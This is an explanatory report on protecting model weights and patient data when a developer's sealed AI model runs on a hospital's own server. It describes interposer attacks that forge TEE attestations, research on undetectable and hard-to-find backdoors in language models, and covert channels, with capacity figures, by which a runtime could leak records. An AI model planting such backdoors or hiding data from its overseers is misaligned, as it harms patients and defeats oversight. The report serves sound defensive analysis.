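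Future hardware might offer a better trade-off. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports replay protection with a 10% performance overhead relative to the encryption that servers use now. The result is experimental, and the hospital cannot buy a processor that uses this research design.

### Four attacks in twelve months

WireTap and Battering RAM came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. Both attacks work on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current one.

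In the WireTap attack on SGX, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted a machine's attestation key using an interposer that reads signals without altering them. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the device can be built from second-hand electronics for under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took less than 45 minutes.

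Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that interferes with memory traffic. The interposer costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, and the attack leaves no trace. It works on both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. On Intel machines, the team could read and write protected memory at will, which also exposed the attestation keys. Battering RAM bypasses the software fixes that both vendors issued for BadRAM, an attack the same group published in 2024.

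Intel told both teams that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks and that the company would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD accepted that an attacker with access to the motherboard might compromise the secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine. It planned no mitigation because its published threat model excludes the attack.

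In October 2025, the WireTap researchers released TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. For a few weeks before that, a developer could still have taken some comfort from the fact that the earlier attack had been shown only on older hardware. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

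Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys, from a fully patched Intel server that Intel's attestation service rated up to date. TDX and SGX share this key, so stealing it undermines both. The team also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the wiring.

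The vendors did not change their position. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server processors as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

TEE.fail could observe DDR5 traffic but could not alter it. DDRop, which a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, can drop writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour. An attacker can install the device in minutes during a single visit and needs only software afterwards. The team has published the board designs, firmware and attack code, so a recipient with moderate skills no longer has to develop the attack.

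DDRop affects Intel's TDX and server SGX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues read a victim virtual machine's memory in plain text and then restored it, leaving the machine's attestation status unchanged. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's firmware issued a valid attestation for it. SC Media reports in *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* that the effect on AMD is more limited, and that Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings and placed the attack outside their threat models.

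### Reading one machine, or unlocking the weights elsewhere

A recipient could launch the sealed model honestly and then use an interposer to inspect the virtual machine's memory. The key and the decrypted weights pass through that memory before the model runs on the GPUs.

A device that only listens is probably a poor tool for copying the weights. Intel says the dictionary method works on low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values, and a model has hundreds of gigabytes of varied numbers. But the recipient already has the encrypted file, so they would only need the key, which is a few dozen bytes long. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from one cryptographic library. Extracting a decryption key would be a different task, but a developer should not assume it would be much harder.

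A recipient can also get the weights key by forging attestation evidence. An attacker with a stolen Intel certification key can certify an attestation key made on any computer, and the broker then releases the weights key to a machine with no protected memory. DDRop's forgery produces a similar result without a stolen key because genuine hardware signs a false measurement, but the attacker must keep a machine with an interposer in it.

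The verifier cannot distinguish a signature made with a stolen key from a genuine one, because its calculation gives the same result whether the key was inside a chip or on a laptop.

Sakurai points out that the vendor's certificate still links the key to the identifier of the processor it came from. A broker that accepts only registered chips can therefore refuse a key stolen from another machine, but not one taken from the hospital's own chip, which is registered.

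How much worse forgery is than reading depends on what the developer ships. If every customer gets the same weights, a thief who reads one machine has the model, and copies can spread. Forgery matters more for models sent later, because a recipient with a working key can collect each new version, and any other model the broker would send to that chip, until the developer removes the chip from its list.

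The server in the hospital example has AMD processors, so on the published evidence the developer's main worry about an interposer would be theft from the running virtual machine rather than forged attestations. Sakurai names SGX and TDX as designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it, and the DDR5 teams demonstrated their forged attestations on Intel. AMD's attestation keys have also leaked, but through Shen and Qin's software-only attack on Milan.

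### Why a stolen CPU key defeats the GPU's attestation too

None of these attacks stole NVIDIA's signing keys. The four interposers fit the slots of removable memory modules, whereas a GPU's memory is fixed to the card. Chuang and colleagues still passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running their workload with no protection.

A GPU attestation shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode answered a challenge. The developer also needs to know that the same GPU will receive the weights. Software in the confidential virtual machine links the two by setting up the encrypted connection to the GPU, requesting its evidence and passing that evidence on. The developer trusts the software to do this correctly because the CPU's attestation contains the right measurement of it.

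An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation doesn't need to run the virtual machine at all. A program on an unprotected computer can claim to be the approved software and present genuine evidence from a GPU elsewhere that will never hold the weights. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The challenge's random number doesn't prevent this in principle, because the attacker can forward it to the distant GPU and return the answer.

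The team demonstrated this on two applications, including a front end for a language model, running under Dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX. A design that tied the GPU's evidence to a particular CPU by some independent means might resist the substitution. As long as the only link between them is software that the CPU attests, the GPU's attestation is no more trustworthy than the CPU's.

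### A threat model that leaves out the owner

Intel and AMD have a reasonable case for their exclusion. They announced it years before the attacks, and they designed these products for data centres, where the operator guards the building. Most attackers work remotely, and memory encryption with strict access control gives substantial protection against them. Protection against interposers would slow down every customer's workloads, and the great majority of customers have no reason to fear an interposer.

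De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the machines. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how the platform is physically protected. In a cloud, this means asking whether the provider's building is secure.

The same advice is awkward for a product meant for customers' premises, such as NVIDIA's blueprint, which also excludes physical attacks from its threat model. If the developer relies on the hospital to keep interposers out, it is trusting the hospital not to steal the model, and sealing was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

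Even with this exclusion, the seal stops an intruder who takes over the hospital's network from copying the weights with an ordinary administrator login, provided the software flaws are patched. It also stops casual copying by staff, so anyone who stole the weights would have to do it deliberately and could not explain it away as a mistake. The developer bears nearly all of the risk from the exclusion, which adds little risk to the patient records because the hospital has every reason to guard its own data.

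Vendors sometimes address physical attacks that their threat models exclude. In December 2025 AMD released firmware against a different physical attack that could let an attacker run code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model and offers the fix as an additional layer of defence. Firmware could fix that problem, but interposers exploit the encryption hardware itself, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change it.

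### What a developer could ask for

Some Intel processors offer a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, that stores a check value with the data. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, and it is available on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It would have stopped only part of DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues could read a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode, but they could forge the measurement of their own virtual machine in either mode. This still exposes the developer, because a rogue virtual machine with an approved measurement can get the key from the broker. The check value also doesn't vary the ciphertext, so it should do little against an interposer that only observes memory traffic.

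Trusted firmware can also check the memory at start-up. Johnson and colleagues describe firmware that searches for different addresses leading to the same place in memory, since an attacker could use such duplicates to get around access controls. BadRAM prompted further checks of this type, but the Battering RAM interposer can pass them by behaving normally until they finish. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the two attacks, confirms that about $50 of hardware defeats the added defences. Monitoring memory speed would have been more promising against TEE.fail, which had to slow the memory down, but DDRop runs at full speed, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

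The developer could also try to detect tampering by using seals on the case, a camera, or a sensor that cuts the power when someone lifts the lid. Seals work only if someone the developer trusts inspects them, and a broken seal reveals the theft only after the weights are gone. A sensor that immediately erases the keys would be better, but the hospital has months to study it and can practice bypassing it on the second server. The server also needs protection during delivery, because someone could install an interposer before it arrives.

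In NVIDIA's Confidential Bare-Metal variant, the developer operates the machines at the customer's site. Hospital staff would still have physical access to the hardware but would no longer have the administrator login, and the interposer attacks require both. Relying only on withholding the login would be unwise, because someone left alone with a machine has many ways to take over its software.

If the developer learns of a compromise, it can revoke the machine. Sakurai observes that revocation through the vendor requires reporting the compromise to the vendor and may then take time, and proposes that organisations certify their own machines so that they can withdraw certificates themselves. Such certificates also prove where a machine is located, which can reduce dependence on the vendor. Sakurai's proposal assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. At the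 hospital, the certificate would correctly identify the server as the hospital's, but it would not protect the weights from the hospital itself, which has physical access to the server. A developer with its own list of registered chips can remove one within minutes, which prevents future releases but does not recover weights that have already leaked. The developer must also have a reason to suspect a compromise, which it may never have if the attack leaves no trace.

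Better hardware would solve more of the problem, but as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix. The consumer version of SGX resisted this class of attack, but it is no longer sold, partly for performance reasons.

In 2024, the year before WireTap, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommended that TEEs for the most sensitive weights should be able to resist physical attack. Neither Intel nor AMD claims that its current server processors can resist an interposer. A developer that follows RAND's advice would keep its most sensitive models out of the hospital's server room for now and send only models whose theft it could tolerate.

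## Can the recipient find out what the sealed model does with its data?

Interposers threaten the developer, but the hospital worries about the software. It gives patient records to a program whose code it did not write and may have no right to read. Its main evidence about that program is the attestation.

Suppose the developer tells the hospital which measurement the approved guest image should have, and the server's attestation reports the same value after launch. The match confirms that a particular image is running, but not how that image behaves, because the measurement is a hash and nobody can work back from a hash to the code. If the developer gave the hospital the hash of an image that secretly keeps a copy of every record, the check would still succeed.

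The match is still somewhat useful. The developer cannot replace the image unnoticed, since a new image would have a new measurement. Hospitals that use the same model could also compare measurements, and a hospital whose measurement differed from all the others would have reason to ask why.

NVIDIA acknowledges this limit in its threat model, which excludes, besides a malicious guest image, vulnerable inference code inside the confidential virtual machine and applications that log payloads (the content of requests and answers). Its container version has the same exclusions. Vulnerable code and payload logging can both be accidental. A programmer may switch on detailed logging to trace a fault and forget to switch it off, leaving patient records in the logs. A bug in the code that reads incoming text may let a specially written referral letter take control of the runtime.

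Some research on confidential inference assumes that this problem does not arise. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) states that the end user trusts the model provider, and treats this as reasonable because people already trust their banks, hospitals and employers. In that setting, however, the hospital is the model provider and the patient is the user. A hospital that runs another company's sealed model is in the patient's position, and may have no comparable reason to trust the developer.

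### Publishing the runtime without the weights

The developer has to hide the weights, but it can publish the inference runtime without revealing them. The hospital can learn much more about what happens to its data if the developer does so.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design separates the program inside the TEE from the model it runs. The program is a generic loader that receives the encrypted weights and architecture from the developer and the inputs from the data owner, runs the model and returns the output. The loader must work with any architecture and contain none of the developer's secrets, because its image is normally unencrypted and anyone who has it could extract those secrets by reverse-engineering it. The loader must also do nothing with the weights or inputs beyond what inference requires.

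Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to open the code to inspection. With shared source, the model owner and the service provider jointly own the code and can both audit it, while open source lets anyone audit it. In a public cloud, the data owner can't audit shared-source code. The hospital is its own service provider, so shared source would be enough for it, but a patients' group or a privacy regulator would still have to rely on the hospital's audit. A well-designed loader rarely changes, so the hospital could keep relying on one audit when the developer releases new weights.

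If the developer keeps the architecture secret, the loader has to receive it as encrypted data along with the weights. This data is harmless if it only lists the layers and their sizes, but some common file formats for models, such as Python's pickle, can carry code that runs when the file is opened. If the loader accepts such files, the hospital can read every line of the loader and still not know what will run. An auditor should therefore check that the loader accepts only a fixed set of mathematical operations. Some developers may resist this restriction, because they gain speed from code written for one particular model, and publishing that code would reveal part of the architecture.

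### From readable source to a known binary

The hospital can read source code, but the server runs a binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source. Suppose the developer shows the hospital clean source code, then adds a few lines that store each record, compiles the result and announces the binary's hash. The hospital finds nothing wrong in its audit and the attestation matches the announced hash, but the server is running a different program from the one the hospital audited.

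For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic hold that when one party controls the build, the others lose their assurance. If the hospital built the binary instead, the developer could no longer be sure that the binary doesn't copy out the weights. An intruder in the build system could also plant code without either party knowing.

A reproducible build solves most of this. The developer and the hospital each compile the same source, and the hospital checks that:

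measurement of the developer's build = measurement of the hospital's build = measurement in the attestation

If all three agree, the program on the server comes from the source that the hospital read. The hospital can then discard its own copy, which it needed only for the comparison. Ordinary build tools insert timestamps, file paths and other details that vary, so getting identical bytes on two machines takes work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a build often has three stages (compiling the program, assembling a container image, and packaging that image for the TEE), and every stage has to be reproducible. They name Bazel as a tool that can produce reproducible builds for Google's confidential-computing service.

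Two identical builds show only that nobody altered the program between source and binary, and only if the build tools are sound. If both parties use the same corrupted compiler, their builds will match even though both are compromised. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that tools for building Intel SGX programs were delivered over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

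The image also contains third-party software, such as a Python interpreter and the PyTorch machine-learning library. Some of this software, including much of NVIDIA's CUDA, is available only as binaries. The hospital can confirm that the image contains NVIDIA's unmodified library but cannot read its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image, adding only what the loader needs and auditing those additions.

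If the build is not reproducible, the hospital's experts could compare the binary with the source using tools such as BinDiff. Few hospitals employ people who can do this, and a small deliberate change may be hard to tell from the harmless differences between two compilations. Alternatively, both parties could adopt a loader that a third party or an open-source project has built and vouched for. That would suit a hospital with a small IT department, but the hospital would then depend on someone else's checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that users must make sure such assurances are legitimate and verifiable.

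### When the developer supplies the image

NVIDIA's blueprint requires less of the developer. NVIDIA says the parties do not need unrestricted review of each other's proprietary source code. Instead, they agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules, attestation evidence and the key-release policy.

NVIDIA adds that high-assurance deployments may still call for source review, a third-party audit, a review of the software bill of materials (a list of the components) or evidence of a reproducible build. It mentions in particular code that handles "customer payloads" and, in the container version, code that handles "regulated payloads". The hospital's inference runtime handles patient records, which are both. NVIDIA's exception therefore appears to cover everything the hospital would do with the model, and the hospital could cite it when negotiating the contract.

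Without such a review, the hospital depends on the developer to keep its promises. A logging rule in a contract gives the hospital a legal claim if the developer breaks the rule, but it doesn't help the hospital notice the breach.

### What the weights could do on their own

The weights remain secret even if the runtime is fully open. On their own, they cannot open a network connection or write to a disk. They also stay fixed while the model answers, so they cannot store one patient's record and reveal it to the next user. Any such leak requires code, which the hospital can look for in the runtime.

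This reasoning holds only if the runtime returns the model's output as text and does nothing else with it. Many systems let a model call tools to, for instance, search a database, run a program or send a message. A model with hidden behaviour in its weights could then do whatever those tools permit. The runtime may also give the model earlier requests or other patients' notes, and the model can repeat anything it receives. Duddu and He (2026) warn in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that running a model inside a TEE does not stop sensitive inputs from appearing in its answers, especially if a user words questions to extract them. An audit of the runtime should therefore cover the model's tools and the text it receives, as well as any logging.

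A model could also hide information in the wording of its answers, but this would help the developer only if the developer received them. Wrong answers are a more direct danger to patients. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only under some condition, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor might usually draft sound discharge letters but recommend one company's drug whenever a record mentions a certain combination of illnesses. Somebody could also deliberately put the trigger in a referral letter or a form that the patient fills in. In either case, no record leaves the building and the runtime does exactly what its source code specifies.

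### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can make tiny changes to any application x, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, to produce an application x′ for which:

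model(x′) = −model(x)

Here 1 stands for approval and −1 for refusal, so the change reverses the decision. The company could sell this service to people who want a loan.

Their most general construction can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The altered model checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature on the rest, and reverses its decision if they do. Only the key holder can produce such signatures. For anyone else who can only query the model, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature, so running more tests doesn't help. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs cannot make a new one.

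Like the bank, the hospital can submit records and read answers but cannot see the weights. Inspecting the weights might expose a signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that withstand inspection, for two types of simple network. The dishonest developer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

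*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea from those networks, which have only one hidden layer, to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n input values into m. The backdoor is a secret pattern that its owner can add to any input to get a different input with almost the same output. The statistical difference between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With strong compression this difference is small, and it limits how well anyone can tell the two apart, however much computing power they have.

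Language models do not normally have such a first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that covers language models, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation that they consider far from practical. So the theory does not show that the developer could hide a backdoor in the hospital's model from an expert with access to the weights, but it does give a strong reason not to treat good test results as proof that the model has no backdoor.

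The hospital might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, which can work if the customer knows how much the trigger changes the input. But a developer who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that still works. The hospital could also convert every record to a standard format before giving it to the model. This would remove triggers that depend on odd spacing or rare characters, but not one that consists of an ordinary medical fact. More training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor either, because the signature-based backdoors can persist through it.

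### What detection methods have found

A recent theoretical result is more encouraging for inspectors. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. The training procedure must then learn the trigger from those labels, and a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the process. The defender's reconstruction of the trigger is:

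h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

S is the set of labelled examples, Train is the training procedure, and B tests whether the backdoor activates on input x. The reconstruction's error rate is at most the larger of the backdoor's two error rates, for missed triggers and false alarms. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way.

Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attack and the reconstruction succeeded when the attacker's secret was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

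This should not reassure the hospital much, because it has neither the weights nor any labelled examples of a trigger. A dishonest developer can also use methods that the result does not cover, such as writing the backdoor directly into the weights or choosing the random numbers.

Access to the weights does not guarantee success either. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Methods that used the model's gradients to search for the trigger never recovered it, and instead found other phrases that got past the model's safeguards.

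The team did better with a cruder method. It inserted each of about 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words) into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. This identified the trigger whenever the backdoor was effective, but the team had included the trigger among the tokens it tested. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model whose safeguards fail very easily deserves suspicion.

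The hospital could try the crude method on a sealed model, because the method needs only questions and answers. The hospital owns the server, so it pays no charge per query and doesn't have to tell the developer what it is testing. The search would take 3.6 million requests, or about 100 hours at ten short answers a second, and would cover only single tokens. The same list yields 576 million two-token phrases, and a trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing.

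Tests without access to the weights do especially badly when the tester does not know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular person under narrow conditions. Five techniques that did not use the weights detected nothing until the auditors knew who that person was. *AI Integrity* (2026) judges such testing inadequate and reports that methods using the weights can often detect backdoors that it misses.

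Those methods may also miss backdoors that work through a model's normal mechanisms, since many of them look for unusual activity inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied a family of models that had deliberately been given harmless triggers, and warns that backdoors planted during initial training may work this way. A developer who controls training from the start can plant a backdoor at that stage.

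### Auditors, public logs and sealed tests

The developer could let an outside auditor inspect the source code and weights, which the hospital is not allowed to see. The auditor would work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement and report only its conclusions. It should also ask for the training data, since *AI Integrity* recommends combining examination of the weights with audits of that data. Lamerton and Roger found that a language model reading samples of training data could pick out planted examples even when they made up a few per cent of the total, though less precisely as the share fell.

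The auditor's report should identify exactly what the firm examined by giving a hash of the weights and the measurement of the guest image, which the hospital can compare with its attestation. The measurement may not cover weights downloaded after launch. Unless the image contains a hash of the approved weights and rejects any others, the developer could send a different model to an audited runtime without changing the measurement. Each new version of the runtime or the weights would also need a new review, which makes frequent updates expensive.

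A public log lets many more people review the runtime. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple publishes the servers' software images and records their measurements in an append-only log, and its devices send data only to servers whose attested software appears in that log. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service has a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

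The hospital could adopt Apple's rule and send records only to software images listed in a public log. The developer could then not secretly give one hospital a special version, and researchers could examine an old image years later. However, a log does not show that anyone has read the code, and it leaves the weights unexamined even if it records their hash.

A TEE can keep the model's weights and the test data private during an audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which the auditor and the model provider load the model, the audit code and the test data into a TEE, run the tests there, attest the results and publish them in a public registry. A group of hospitals could use this to test a model on several thousand real cases without showing the developer the records. The developer could not tune the model to those cases because it would never have seen them.

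Such tests can measure how good the discharge letters are, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. The audit code could in principle examine the weights instead and release only a verdict. The developer would then want to inspect the audit code, because a dishonest auditor could write code that hides parts of the weights in its results.

### Attesting properties of a model

An ordinary attestation covers the software that a machine loaded. A property attestation also covers a particular operation, such as training a model or testing it, together with the operation's inputs and outputs. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system of this type for language models using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. When someone tests a model, the signed evidence includes:

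Hash(model), Hash(tokenizer), Hash(test data), Hash(score)

The attestation connects a particular model to a particular score, and the hospital can check it without seeing the model. Attestations can also form a chain. If one shows that the developer fine-tuned a model on a certain dataset, and another shows that a model with the same hash wrote today's discharge letter, the hospital knows that this fine-tuning contributed to the letter.

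Large datasets made this harder to build. They may not fit in protected memory, so the training program reads records in random order from a disk that the host could tamper with. An ordinary hash changes with the order of the records. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record separately, together with its position i in the dataset, and multiply the results using modular arithmetic:

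dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n)

The product is the same in any order, so random sampling does not affect it. Including the position reveals whether the host has swapped one record for another. The overhead is below 11% for common operations but can be higher for work on data that stay on disk. Preparing one such dataset took 379 seconds instead of 236.

The hospital cannot interpret a dataset's hash without a reference value to compare it with. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on a trusted authority to supply reference values, and someone would have to take on that role for medical training data. The system can also attest only to the results of operations that someone can define. It can attest to a test score, but not to the absence of backdoors in general, because nobody has a procedure that establishes this.

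Proof of correct training would not rule out backdoors hidden in the random numbers used in training either, because the tampered numbers look random even to someone who examines them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the customer could supply the numbers, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. The hospital can use neither method for a model the developer has already trained.

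How far the hospital can trust the evidence also depends on who owns the machine that signs it. Training takes place on the developer's hardware, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. A developer could fit an interposer to its own Intel servers and forge evidence about training, just as a dishonest recipient could forge evidence about its own server. Evidence about the model's answers is more convincing to the hospital because it comes from a machine the hospital physically controls.

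Duddu and He concentrate on those answers. Their system hashes the weights at start-up, so it also covers weights that arrive separately from the image. For each answer, it signs a statement that links the weights, the system prompt, the input and the output. If a discharge letter was dangerously wrong, an investigator could establish which weights had produced it and from which record. This would make it difficult for the developer to blame a different version of the model, though it would not prevent the harm.

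The system also includes a second language model that checks each answer for information the data owner has marked as sensitive. If it finds any, the system rewrites the answer before releasing it. Duddu and He report negligible leakage in tests on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, with accuracy on unrelated tasks falling by less than six percentage points. The filter protects against users who try to extract each other's data. A discharge letter has to contain the patient's details, so the filter would be more useful to the hospital in a shared service, such as one that answers research questions about many patients' notes.

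For discharge letters, the hospital could instead run a second, open-weight model outside the sealed environment to compare each draft with the record and flag any recommendation that the record does not support. The second model would miss subtle bias and make its own mistakes, but the hospital could set it up without the developer's cooperation.

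## Can a sealed model contact its owner?

The hospital can use a second model to check the discharge letters, but this won't show whether the sealed software also sends copies of the patient records elsewhere. Sending them would require egress, a path out of the protected environment or the hospital's network. The hospital can't simply forbid egress, because a sealed model usually has to contact a key broker before it can start.

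In NVIDIA's tested configuration, the confidential virtual machine opens encrypted web connections to Fortanix's attestation and key services and to "approved artifact or application endpoints", which each deployment must define. Operators also monitor attestation "heartbeats", so some contact apparently continues after launch. A developer could have six legitimate reasons for contact.

| Purpose | Who starts it | Can the hospital read it? | What happens if the hospital blocks it |
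|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the weights key | The guest image | No, the broker encrypts the key for the TEE | The model does not start |
| Checking attestation | The guest image connects and the verifier sends a challenge | Only if the developer allows a readable format | The broker withholds the key |
| Renewing permission to run | The guest image, on a timer | Only if the developer allows a readable format | The model stops when its current permission expires |
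| Updates | Hospital staff or the guest image | The software usually, the weights never | The old version runs until the broker refuses it |
| Metering (counting use for the bill) | The guest image or the hospital's own application | Yes, if the hospital does the counting | The developer cannot bill by use |
| Fault reports | The guest image or hospital staff | Yes, if staff send them | The developer takes longer to fix faults |

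A crash report can include a copy of the program's memory at the moment it failed, and that memory may hold patient records. The *Conclusion* of NVIDIA's blueprint gives the data owner control over telemetry (automatic reports on how a system is running). The hospital could exercise that control by having its staff read each report before sending it, or by allowing only numeric error codes from a fixed list.

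### What the hospital controls, and what it cannot read

The hospital's main advantage is owning the network. In NVIDIA's threat model, the data owner is in charge of egress, and the platform operator can block the network entirely. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* makes the platform operator and the security team responsible for recording the firewall rules and permitted destinations.

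In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the protected program has no network connection of its own. It passes messages through a fixed tunnel to ordinary programs that the machine's operator runs on the host. The hospital's staff can therefore log, delay or block any message to the developer, a degree of control that a customer of a remote API doesn't have.

A sensible firewall would block all outbound traffic except to the key broker's address. If the guest image tried to send records to any other server, the firewall would block and log the attempt. The hospital has to keep its list of allowed addresses up to date, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such lists can be too broad or become outdated when the image changes.

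The firewall can't check what the guest image sends to the permitted address. The hospital sees when a message leaves, where it goes and how long it is, but the content is encrypted. Some organisations deal with this by decrypting their staff's web traffic at a proxy that presents its own certificate. A well-built guest image would reject that certificate, because a recipient could use the same method to intercept the weights key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call such an interception "potentially devastating". The developer has a good reason for the encryption, but it also hides anything else the guest image puts in the message. A 2,000-byte patient record could leave in a single request, and the hospital would see only a slightly longer message.

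The companies that sell the technology recognise the problem. Writing for Fortanix, Jaiswal (2026) says in *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data* that an enterprise cannot verify that a developer's runtime does not quietly send prompts back. He then claims the attestation boundary that protects the weights also stops the runtime from sending out enterprise data. This does not follow, because the boundary prevents the host from looking in, while the runtime is already inside and can send out whatever the network allows. To prevent a leak, somebody has to inspect the runtime or restrict its connections.

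### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have known about this problem for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's proprietary program. The program might pass the data to its owner, and the customer would generally see no sign of this, whereas a program that did its job badly would give wrong answers as evidence. The confinement problem is how to run any program, including a malicious one, so that it can't leak the customer's data.

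Lampson listed ways a program might leak data to its owner. It could keep the data until its owner next ran the program, write them to a file the owner can read, or send a message. It could encode them in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it used the processor and disk, so that another program on the same machine could read the message from changes in speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel because nobody had intended it for communication. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel that the program misuses. Specialists now tend to call that misuse information hiding, and they count hidden uses of storage among covert channels.

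His remedy, masking, is to let the customer decide everything the program can put into a channel. For example, the customer calculates the bill from the vendor's published prices, and the vendor can refuse the order. The hospital could meter usage this way, because its own application forwards every request and can count them. If the guest image reported the count instead, a monthly figure of up to a million requests could carry about 20 bits, enough to identify one patient in a million. A flat annual fee would avoid metering.

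Where full masking would add too much overhead, Lampson suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry and accepting some leakage. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. This is fairly good news for the hospital, because its messages to the developer travel through legitimate channels.

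### How much one random value can carry

Suppose the developer agrees to make renewals readable. Each renewal has a fixed format, the hospital knows what every field should contain, and the guest image can choose only one of them, a 32-byte random value that makes the message unique. A dishonest image could encrypt 32 bytes of a patient record with a key it shares with the developer and send the result as the random value. Encrypted data look random, so the hospital would find nothing wrong. With one renewal an hour, the channel carries:

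32 bytes × 24 renewals = 768 bytes a day

2,000 bytes ÷ 32 bytes = 62.5, so 63 renewals for one patient record

The whole record, about a page of text, would leave the hospital in 63 hours. A thief who wanted only the main facts could get them sooner, because a single renewal could identify a patient and list 13 diagnoses. A ten-digit patient number fits in 5 bytes, and a code from a list of 65,536 diagnoses fits in 2.

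These figures show the channel's capacity and are not evidence that any developer has misused such a channel. At this rate it could carry about 140 full records a year, which would be useless to a developer who wanted training data but more than enough to find out whether a particular politician had cancer.

The hospital can reduce the capacity in several ways:

| Arrangement | Patient data it could carry | Time to send 2,000 bytes |
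|---|---|---|
| Hourly renewal | 768 bytes a day | 63 hours |
| Daily renewal | 32 bytes a day | 63 days |
| Weekly renewal | 32 bytes a week | 63 weeks |
| Hourly renewal through a relay that supplies the random value, with eight possible sending times | 9 bytes a day | About 222 days |
| One activation, before any patient data arrive | None | Never |

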